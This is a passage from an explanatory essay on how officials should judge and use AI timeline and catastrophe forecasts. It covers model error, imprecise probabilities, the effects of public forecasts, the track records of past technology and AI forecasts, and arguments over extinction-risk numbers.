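Next, the forecaster opens a casino and takes bets on which band the fish will be in four weeks later, when his probabilities still look good. He pays out at odds of one divided by the model's probability, so a winning £1 bet on a 10% event returns £10. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each. Each picks a range of probabilities, such as 1/16 to 1/8, and stakes a tenth of his money on events in that range. None of them knows anything the casino doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times their starting money and the other two are broke. Frigg and colleagues then ran 2,048 casinos with £1 million each. Most went bankrupt within a few rounds,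 and the last closed after 40 rounds.

The casino's losses came from the long odds. If the model gives a 1-in-200 chance to something that happens one time in 20, the casino pays £200 for each winning £1, or an average of £10 for every £1 staked. A government that skips a cheap precaution because a model puts the risk at 0.5% is making the same kind of bet.

Frigg and colleagues tentatively propose refusing to offer very long odds. When the casino treated every event as at least 5% likely, only two gamblers still made money. At a floor of 10% one did, and at 20% none did. The resulting numbers add up to more than 100%, so they are not probabilities, and Frigg and colleagues leave open how to make decisions with them. The numbers do have one fairly clear use. An official who adopts a floor of 10% will take a precaution with a cost-loss ratio of 5% whatever the forecast.

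A small error in a model's form can also matter even when the system isn't chaotic. In an invented example, two forecasters model AI capability, A, which starts at 1 and speeds up its own improvement. One assumes that A grows at a rate of 0.5 × A per year, the other at 0.5 × A^1.1. After two years their figures are 2.7 and 2.9, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. After ten years they are 148 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are about 1,800 and just over a million. In year 20 the second model's figure becomes infinite. If danger begins at 1,000, the first forecaster expects it in year 14 and the second in year 10. Either could publish a narrow range around that date by varying the starting data but not the exponent.

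### How often small errors ruin a model

Critics dispute how far the fish pond example generalises. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) accept that errors in a model's form, known as the "hawkmoth effect" by analogy with the butterfly effect, sometimes dominate. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy made landfall in 2012, a European weather model predicted its landfall in New York very accurately, while an American model predicted that it would go out to sea. The differences between the two models mattered more than any uncertainty about the current weather. But Nabergall and colleagues argue that such cases are not the norm, and that small changes to a climate model usually have little effect on its broad results.

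Nabergall and colleagues also attack the mathematics behind the general claim. Frigg and colleagues had argued that most nonlinear models are "structurally unstable", which means roughly that arbitrarily small changes to the equations can change the system's behaviour. In a strongly chaotic system, almost every nearby starting point leads somewhere different, so a small measurement error is likely to matter. Nabergall and colleagues answer that there is no equally natural way to say that almost every nearby model behaves differently. An unstable system has some nearby models that do, but the forecaster's model need not be one of them. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) makes the related objection that the case against climate models is an argument by analogy, and that many real models differ from the pond in ways that weaken it.

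Frigg and colleagues conceded in 2014 that their step from structural instability to bad probabilities was a plausibility argument, not a proof. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith nevertheless reject the criticisms and maintain that instability limits in principle what a decision maker can learn from an imperfect model's probabilities.

Averaging over many models may not solve the problem. Frigg and colleagues argue that nobody can define the set of all possible models or say without arbitrariness how likely each one is, and that the set a forecaster can actually run may not include a good one. Waiting may not help either. The pond's two sets of results had begun to look alike again by week 16, but by then they were too spread out to give much information about where the fish would be. A system that keeps changing, like the climate, also need not settle down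 in this way.

Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Frigg and colleagues want modellers to show that their model is stable before anyone relies on its probabilities. Nabergall and colleagues want evidence for each model and each decision, which seems the better general rule. But AI timeline models have little of that evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, finds that estimates of some key inputs span several orders of magnitude, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or test them under other assumptions. An official can still use such a model to learn which assumptions matter, but she has little reason to trust it when it makes a risk look too small to act on.

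### When advisers cannot agree on one probability

Good's proof assumes the decision maker has a single probability for every possibility. Many officials have no such number and may be able to say only that the chance of an event is between 10% and 50%. Philosophers represent beliefs like this with a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members each assign an exact probability.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows how free information can then look harmful. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to pick an urn and draw a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

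Now suppose you can ask which urn the coin picked. If you hear "X", the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%, because X might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles. The same is true of Y. Either answer therefore turns a precise 50% into a completely vague probability, which philosophers call dilation. The bet is now worth somewhere between −1 and 3. Someone who judges each option by its worst case will turn it down and get 0. They can foresee this, so they would pay up to 1 to avoid hearing the answer.

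Policy advisers can produce the same effect. In another invented example, two advisers agree that there is a 30% chance of a dangerous AI capability within five years. Preparing costs 40 and being caught unprepared costs 100, so doing nothing is cheaper, with an expected cost of 30. The government is about to learn whether the leading AI companies are publishing less of their research, which both advisers think is as likely as not. One adviser believes that companies publish less when they have something to hide, so she would put the risk at 50% if they publish less and 10% if they don't. The other believes that they publish less when they have nothing to report, so he would put the risk at 10% if they publish less and 50% if they don't. Whatever the news, one adviser will warn of a 50% risk. A government that plans for the worst case will then prepare at a cost of 40, which is 10 more than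 its expected cost without the news.

Good's theorem still holds for each adviser alone. If she were in charge, she would prepare only when the companies went quiet, at an average cost of 25, so the news is worth 5 by her estimate. It is also worth 5 by his. The harm comes entirely from the rule the government uses to combine their views.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every committee member thinks some other option is better. After the news, the government may either prepare or do nothing, because the advisers disagree. Bradley and Steele prove that, under this rule, hearing free evidence is always permissible. The rule still permits each member's favourite response to each possible answer, and by Good's theorem she expects those responses to do at least as well as deciding without the evidence. So no member can be sure that refusing the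 evidence is better. Refusing it may also be permissible, but it is never required. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better than this, and that rules that can require someone to pay to avoid evidence, such as the worst-case rule, are worse.

In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that someone who represents uncertainty with a set of probabilities is in some situations better off ignoring free information, even when it is relevant, partly because doing so avoids dilation. In the example, a government that followed the right adviser would save 5, and one that followed the wrong adviser would lose 15, because it would prepare in exactly the wrong cases. A government with no reason to trust one adviser over the other can sensibly decide in advance that news about publishing will not change its plan. It can still let people collect the news, which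 might later help to show which adviser was right.

### When other people use the forecast

Most AI forecasts are public, so companies, investors and rival governments read them too. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows how a truthful public signal can leave people worse off on average, even if everyone interprets it correctly.

In their model, people choose actions that they want to be close to some unknown quantity and also close to what others choose. All of them have a private estimate, and all hear the same public one. For AI, the unknown quantity might be the date by which companies need to be ready for some new capability, with each company also anxious not to be out of step with its rivals. Let α be the precision of the public forecast (one divided by the variance of its error), β the precision of each private estimate, and m the weight, from 0 to 1,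 that each company puts on matching the others. As evidence, the public forecast deserves a weight of α/(α + β). But it is also the best clue to what everyone else will do, so each company gives it a weight of

α / (α + β(1 − m))

The average squared error of the companies' choices is then

[α + β(1 − m)²] / [α + β(1 − m)]²

With β = 1 and m = 0.75, the results are as follows.

| Precision of the public forecast | Weight it deserves as evidence | Weight companies give it | Average squared error |
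|---|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A poor public forecast raises the error by a third. Companies' private mistakes point in different directions, but a mistake in the public forecast pushes all of them the same way. No company can do better by ignoring the forecast, because the others will still use it.

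In a comment published in 2006, Lars Svensson replied that public information does harm only under unusual conditions. Making the public signal more precise lowers welfare only if people care more about matching each other than about being right (m above one half) and the signal is less than one eighth as precise as their private information. He added that a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than none. Both points follow from the formula, but the one-eighth limit applies to small improvements in an existing signal. A forecast is worse than no forecast over a wider range, whenever its precision is below 2m − 1 times the private precision, or one half in the table.

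The condition probably fails for most government offices, since they know less about AI than public forecasters do. It more plausibly holds for the leading AI companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative data on how far AI is automating AI research, such as internal productivity figures, is proprietary. The companies may therefore have much better private information than any public forecaster, as well as strong reasons to keep pace with one another.

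The harm also depends on the assumption that agreement has no value to society. In Morris and Shin's model, one person's gain from matching others is offset by others' losses, but the wartime general's staff needed shared planning assumptions. In the table's second row, the public forecast cuts the variance of the companies' choices around their own average from 1.00 to 0.44. If society cared about that spread as much as about error, the sum of the two would fall from 2.00 to 1.78, and even this poor forecast would help.

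### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In Morris and Shin's model the unknown quantity stays fixed whatever people do, but the arrival of an AI capability may depend on what they do. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, uses "reflexivity" for cases in which studying or theorising about something influences it. Sarma and colleagues apply the idea to AI timelines. Forecasts that AGI is near can attract money and talent and so speed up development, while forecasts that it is far away can reduce investment or make people complacent. A forecast can also give people a useful common target, as Moore's law did for chip makers, and shared timelines might help people coordinate safety research. Sarma and colleagues describe these effects but do not measure them.

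The running example gives an idea of how strong a race would have to be to cancel a forecast's benefit. Take the version in which preparing only cuts the damage from 100 to 40, where following the weak forecasters saves 1.6. They give a false "yes" with probability 0.28. If a published "yes" sets off a race, some of those false alarms will come true, and each one costs the prepared government a further 40. The saving disappears once the race turns one false alarm in seven into a real arrival. The good forecasters save 8, and even if every one of their false alarms came true, following them would still save 2.4. A weak forecast therefore needs much more protection against this failure than a good one. (If a race also made the capability more dangerous when it arrived, both margins would shrink.)

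A false "no" does harm by making people complacent. In the original version of the example, where preparing prevents all the damage, the good forecasters miss an arrival with probability 0.03. If companies also heard the "no" and abandoned their own safety work, the loss from an unprepared arrival might rise above 100, but it would have to reach about 393 before the forecast did more harm than good.

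Reactions to a forecast also distort the forecaster's record. A forecast that an event will happen counts as correct even if it started the race that led to the event, and so helped to cause the damage. When a warning prompts precautions that prevent the event, it counts as a false alarm, even though it may have been the most valuable forecast.

Following a forecast can also do harm when other people have adapted to what a decision maker would do without it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence about either, and puts $1 in that one. A friend who has looked offers you a note naming the right box, and you think the note is 90% reliable. If you ignore the note, you are sure to get the dollar. If you follow it, you win 90 cents on average. Governments face the same problem when companies, courts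 and allies have arranged their affairs around an existing policy. An adviser who recommends a change because of a forecast should take into account what those arrangements are worth.

Finally, reactions can make forecasts look more independent than they are. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so can make the same errors. Five forecasts that all moved after the same announcement may provide little more evidence than one.

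### A checklist for a live decision

1. Write down the cost-loss ratio before looking at the forecast. If the forecast would reverse the decision, work out how wrong its probability would have to be to reverse it back, and look for any record of errors that large. Demand more evidence for a low number that would cancel a cheap precaution.
2. Ask the modellers to change one equation, such as the one for how much AI speeds up AI research, and fit the model to the same past data. If the recommended action changes, treat the published range as too narrow.
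3. Before a report or test result arrives, ask each adviser what every possible result would mean. If they would read the same result in opposite ways, agree now on who or what will settle the matter, or agree that the result will not change the plan.
4. List the other readers who could affect the outcome, and what each would do after a "yes" and after a "no". If a rival would speed up or a partner would relax, include that cost, and consider whether to publish the forecast together with the planned response.
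5. Trace each supporting forecast back to its data and its authors, and count those that share a source as one.

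## Judging how accurate a long-range AI forecast is likely to be

To decide how much to discount a forecast, an official needs to know how often similar forecasts have come true. Nobody has that figure for AI timelines, because the events they predict have not happened yet. The official can still check how accurate long-range forecasts on other subjects have been, how the few AI forecasts whose dates have passed turned out, and how far forecasters have moved their dates from year to year.

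### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy tried to find out how accurate past forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead had been. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was hard to learn much from them, often because they were so vague. One 1964 forecast was that automation would progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might describe a chess computer or a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check.

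Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Few forecasting exercises offered a baseline such as a simple trend line, so a good score might mean only that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who ran or funded even the best-known exercises had ever checked the results.

He commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, but some of its verdicts were odd because the researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, someone forecast which antennas three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the researchers marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Another forecaster expected 55.2% of Canadian women of working age to be in registered employment in 1990. The real figure was 58.5%, but it had passed 55% in 1985,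 so the researchers counted this as a miss too.

Muehlhauser found reason to doubt the popular claim that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years. In the data from Tetlock's long study of political and economic judgement, experts' accuracy started low and declined slowly. Their forecasts for one or two years ahead accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years ahead, accounted for about 13%.

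### How technology forecasts have done

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the method and the time horizon mattered. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that the success rates in that study were 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for those 11 or more years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 passed if the event came between 2004 and 2016. Misses were as likely to be too early as too late.

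Kott and Perconti got a much higher figure in their own study. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their sources included a Brookings Institution book and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had qualified a working system in tests, put one on sale or fielded one experimentally.

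The two studies judged timing differently. If a technology arrived 15 years earlier than forecast, the forecast counted as correct in the military study but would have counted as wrong in the other. Forecasting that something will exist by a certain date is easier than forecasting roughly when it will arrive, which is what an AI timeline tries to do. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, which probably raised the average accuracy. But they deleted qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", which probably lowered it.

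The 0.76 is roughly the share of predicted technologies that arrived. A hit rate would be the share of arriving technologies that somebody had predicted, and Kott and Perconti did not count the ones that every forecaster missed. A government that does nothing by default can still use their figure, since it approximates the event's probability after a "yes". A government that already prepares needs to know how often events happen after a "no", and neither study measured that. Kott and Perconti themselves regard the gap as serious, because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may meet it in an enemy's hands. (They also assert that an inaccurate and potentially misleading forecast is "worse than no forecast at all", though in the cost-loss model that depends on the decision.)

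Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than others. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about gathering and processing information had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967 had called very likely in the last third of the century. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. According to Open Philanthropy, the best-rated forecasts included the widespread business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain why.

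Albright attributes this advantage to steady trends already under way in 1967, as computers became more powerful and less expensive. If so, forecasts of the computing power available for AI should share the advantage, but forecasts of what AI will be able to do with that power may not, and they have a much worse record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

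### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on forecasts over decades comes from questions that Tetlock asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 and could fully score only in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that, within 5, 10 and 25 years, each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back this with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear events and 23% of the border events happened.

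Tetlock and colleagues counted how often forecasts above and below 50% turned out right. These counts can be used to calculate the inputs to the cost-loss model. In the table, a "yes" is a forecast probability above 50%, and skill is the improvement on the base rate's Brier score.

| Forecasters | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Event's probability after a "yes" | Event's probability after a "no" | Skill |
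|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear questions, specialists | 74% | 2% | 77% | 2% | 56% |
| Nuclear questions, others | 41% | 2% | 55% | 4% | 25% |
| Border questions, specialists | 37% | 2% | 76% | 9% | 24% |
| Border questions, others | 34% | 2% | 73% | 10% | 28% |

Both groups beat the base rate on both subjects, even though nobody could have known those base rates in advance. Specialists had a large advantage on nuclear weapons and none on borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering of a bomb follows well-understood principles, whereas the politics of secession does not.

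Taken at face value, the nuclear specialists' forecasts would have helped any official with a cost-loss ratio between 0.02 and 0.77. Border forecasts were less useful to officials with low ratios. An official with a ratio of 0.05 should have prepared even when the specialists called a border change unlikely, because 9% of those changes happened.

These figures make long-range forecasting look more accurate than it generally is. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a "sporting chance", and they call the period placid. The nuclear hits also all come from India, Pakistan and North Korea, counted once for each forecaster and horizon. A single different event could have changed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, while the others put it at 18%, and the specialists scored better because no war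 happened. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists' Brier score on those questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

### How AI forecasts have done so far

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

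| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

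Faster progress in language models would raise the figures in all four rows, so the rows amount to one large mistake about the pace of AI between 2022 and 2025 rather than four independent ones. The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much of it. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. An official therefore can't correct these forecasts with a general rule that forecasters expect too much, or too little, of new technology.

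Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or trends that continued. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

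For longer timelines, the only record is of how people have changed their minds.

| Forecasters | When they forecast | Milestone | Date they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large survey of AI researchers | 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 |
| Large survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Large survey of AI researchers | 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
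| Large survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2025 | AGI | About 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | By January 2026 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes this century | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes this century | 2047 |

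The survey's median for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Sarma and colleagues, who report the survey, count the general move towards earlier dates as a strong signal. The move shows that earlier forecasts were too late in light of what people now know, but not that dates will keep getting earlier. A forecaster who expects to bring her date forward next year already has a reason to bring it forward now, so a well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict which way her next revision will go. The 13-year revision also shows how uncertain the median was. If one year of news could move it that far, it gives very little support to a policy that depends on whether the milestone comes in 2047 or 2055.

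The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than news does. In 2023, the same researchers forecast that full automation of labour would come 69 years after machines that outperform humans at every task, though an official might read the two phrases as equivalent. The time businesses would need to adopt the machines seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues say that changing how a question is framed, while keeping the definition, can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

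Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again within about a year. The first move may be smaller than it seems, since 2027 was the most likely year in *AI 2027*, not the median. The milestones also differ slightly. The difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little when a government is deciding whether to start building expertise, but it matters when deciding whether a testing laboratory needs to open next year or in three years. Sarma and colleagues overlook the second kind of decision when they describe the difference as having little practical consequence.

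The forecasts from the institute's panel and from Lifland and colleagues differ by more than 20 years, partly because they define their milestones differently. The panel's AGI has to excel in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at one job. But Lifland and colleagues also put a 35% to 65% chance on AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so the two groups also disagree about how quickly AI will advance.

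Several of these figures are already out of date. Researchers answered the survey behind the 2047 median in 2023, before the Olympiad result, so it is a poor guide to what they think now. Kokotajlo kept his 2030 date for less than a year. Sarma and colleagues wrote that, on the long-run trend, AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s. Leading models had already reached 12-hour tasks by February 2026, and if task length keeps doubling every seven months, as on that trend, they will reach 40-hour tasks in early 2027. MMLU, one of the tests on which the 2022 forecasters went wrong, no longer distinguishes the best models. The next large set of the tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

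### The case against using probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for forecasts that AI will cause human extinction.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate the chance that someone will build a superhuman AI or lose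 control of it.

Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory, as scientists can for asteroids. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Estimates of the brain's computation are shaky, and even a good one would not help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

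That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend only by pointing to a good record. Judgements of AI extinction risk vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the published chart. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

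Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that people could not tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% for any event less likely than that, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F gets the better score.

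The calculation uses the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Only 1% of events have probabilities below G's floor, and on those F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01, so over all events it is of the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Chance gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts the average is uncertain by about √(0.1/N). That uncertainty becomes small compared with F's advantage only when N is of the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score the advantage is smaller still, and about a trillion forecasts are needed.

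Most of that hundred million is needed because F and G never predict the same events, so luck on the other 99% of questions outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel, because their scores could differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. About 1,500 such events would then be enough to separate them. On average, seven or eight would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply 15. A cruder test would catch a forecaster who exaggerates more. If she gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, her own forecasts imply that the probability of that outcome was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

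Inflated small probabilities can therefore be detected where there are hundreds of comparable rare events to ask about, but there are none for the loss of control of a superhuman AI. The scoring argument adds less to the case than its huge number suggests, and the case depends mainly on the lack of a reference class. The tournament gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support on that point. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their views on long-run risks, so an official cannot use short-run scores to decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%.

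They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates of unlikely events upward, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens takes an infinite penalty. They object on political grounds too, arguing that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that "a forecaster feels it is 10%" does not meet that standard.

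Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on specific tests or effects on the economy, because these are neither unique nor rare and a forecaster can build up a record on them. But they worry that milestones can be ambiguous. In 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought revealed little about whether AI could replace workers.

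### Replies to the argument

Defenders of explicit probabilities reply that someone who calls a risk "negligible" is forecasting too, and that readers will interpret the word in very different ways. Numbers also let readers see how people respond to news. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides of the question.

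This is a good argument for publishing numbers, but a weaker one for acting on numbers about extinction. The Ukraine question had a deadline about a year away, and satellite pictures and troop movements provided new evidence every week. Defenders also hope that records on short-run AI questions will show whose judgement to trust on the larger ones. The tournament has not supported that hope so far, though its 38 questions are a small sample and only some concerned AI.

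Another objection comes from a reader's comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which claims that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of catastrophe. The reader asked how anyone can be confident that a restriction would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also be good if the risk is high.

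Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that they set aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low because people who want to restrict others' freedom rely on high forecasts, and so bear the burden of proof. This argument is reasonable for a severe restriction, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. It is much less persuasive for a minor precaution against a large loss, where believing a forecast that is too low does far more harm than believing one that is too high. The dispute is therefore partly about which policies people have in mind.

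### Checking the inputs of a milestone forecast

Milestone forecasts often come from models, so an official can ask which input determines the date. For example, METR's measure of the length of software tasks that leading models can complete stood at 12 hours in February 2026, and it has to double 3.8 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours. At the long-run doubling time of seven months, that would happen around May 2028. At the pace since March 2024, a doubling roughly every three months, it would happen around February 2027. The choice of which years to fit therefore moves the date by 15 months, and that doesn't include uncertainty about whether the tasks represent real work.

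Suppose a modeller assumes that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the next takes 6.3, and infinitely many doublings fit into 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months. The forecast task length becomes infinite by the end of 2031, whether it starts at 12 hours or 12 seconds. The measurements that the forecast appears to rest on therefore hardly affect the date, which comes almost entirely from the assumed speed-up.

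In 2025 a critic writing as titotal made this objection to the timeline model published with *AI 2027*, part of which used such a curve. The objection doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because AI may well speed up its own development. Evidence on whether each doubling really takes less time than the last could change such a forecast a great deal, while better measurements of current models would barely change it.

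### Rating a forecast

Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that people use to judge AI's progress.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power used for AI | High | More computing power may not bring the expected abilities |
| Investment by companies | High | Investors can be wrong, as in a bubble |
| Direction in which timelines have moved | High | Definitions differ and the people asked are not a fair sample |
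| Steady gains from larger models and more data | Medium | A change in methods could end the pattern |
| Specific years | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to inputs |
| Effects on the economy | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it has predicted anything, so "high" for computing power does not mean that it can predict when AGI will arrive. Language models drafted most of the text of Sarma and colleagues' report, and the human researchers checked and revised it. The third "high" looks generous because surveys, prediction markets and models may all have moved in response to the same few product releases, and Kokotajlo's dates have moved later as well as earlier. Economic effects are rated low, although Narayanan and Kapoor hope that forecasters will turn to them. Forecasts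 of economic effects would be more useful than test scores if they were accurate, but nobody has yet shown that they are.

An official can rate a forecast in six steps, illustrated here with the November 2026 forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027.

1. Put the forecast into a form that someone could score. It needs an event, a date, a probability and a statement of what governments are assumed to do. The example has a fairly clear event and assumes no deliberate slowdown, but "likely" needs a number. A risk estimate that already includes a strong government response can't show whether the response is necessary.
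2. Find the kind of claim in the table. The example names a year, so its robustness is low, even though it draws on stronger signals such as growth in computing power.
3. Start from the nearest scored record, and adjust from there. Technology forecasts for a particular year succeeded about 40% of the time up to ten years ahead and 14% of the time beyond that. Forecasts that an information technology would exist by some date did far better. Forecasts of AI test scores made in 2022 were too low.
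4. Compare the forecast with a plain extension of the current trend. If it differs, find the input responsible and ask what evidence supports that input.
5. Use past revisions as a minimum margin of error. The forecasters' own dates have moved by about three years in each direction, and the researchers' survey by 13. The agency choosing between a two-year and a ten-year call-centre contract can ignore the difference between 2027 and 2030, since both dates fall within the longer contract. It can't ignore the difference between 2027 and 2050.
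6. For a catastrophe with no comparable events, don't choose a single number. Take the credible estimates and see whether the cost-loss ratio lies outside their range. If the range runs from 0.38% to 3%, a precaution with a ratio of 0.1% is worth taking under every estimate, and one with a ratio of 10% under none. For a ratio of 1%, the forecasts cannot settle the decision.

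## How decision makers use the forecasts they are given

In the running example, the weak forecast did harm only because the government took it as a "no" and acted as if the danger had gone. Even if an official rates a forecast carefully, a committee can still misuse it. Psychologists, economists and weather researchers have studied what people do with forecasts, through experiments with officials and field studies of farmers. Very little of this work concerns AI. Most of the people studied also had an advantage over AI policymakers, because they could see every season, or every night, whether the forecast had been right.

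### Numbers and false confidence

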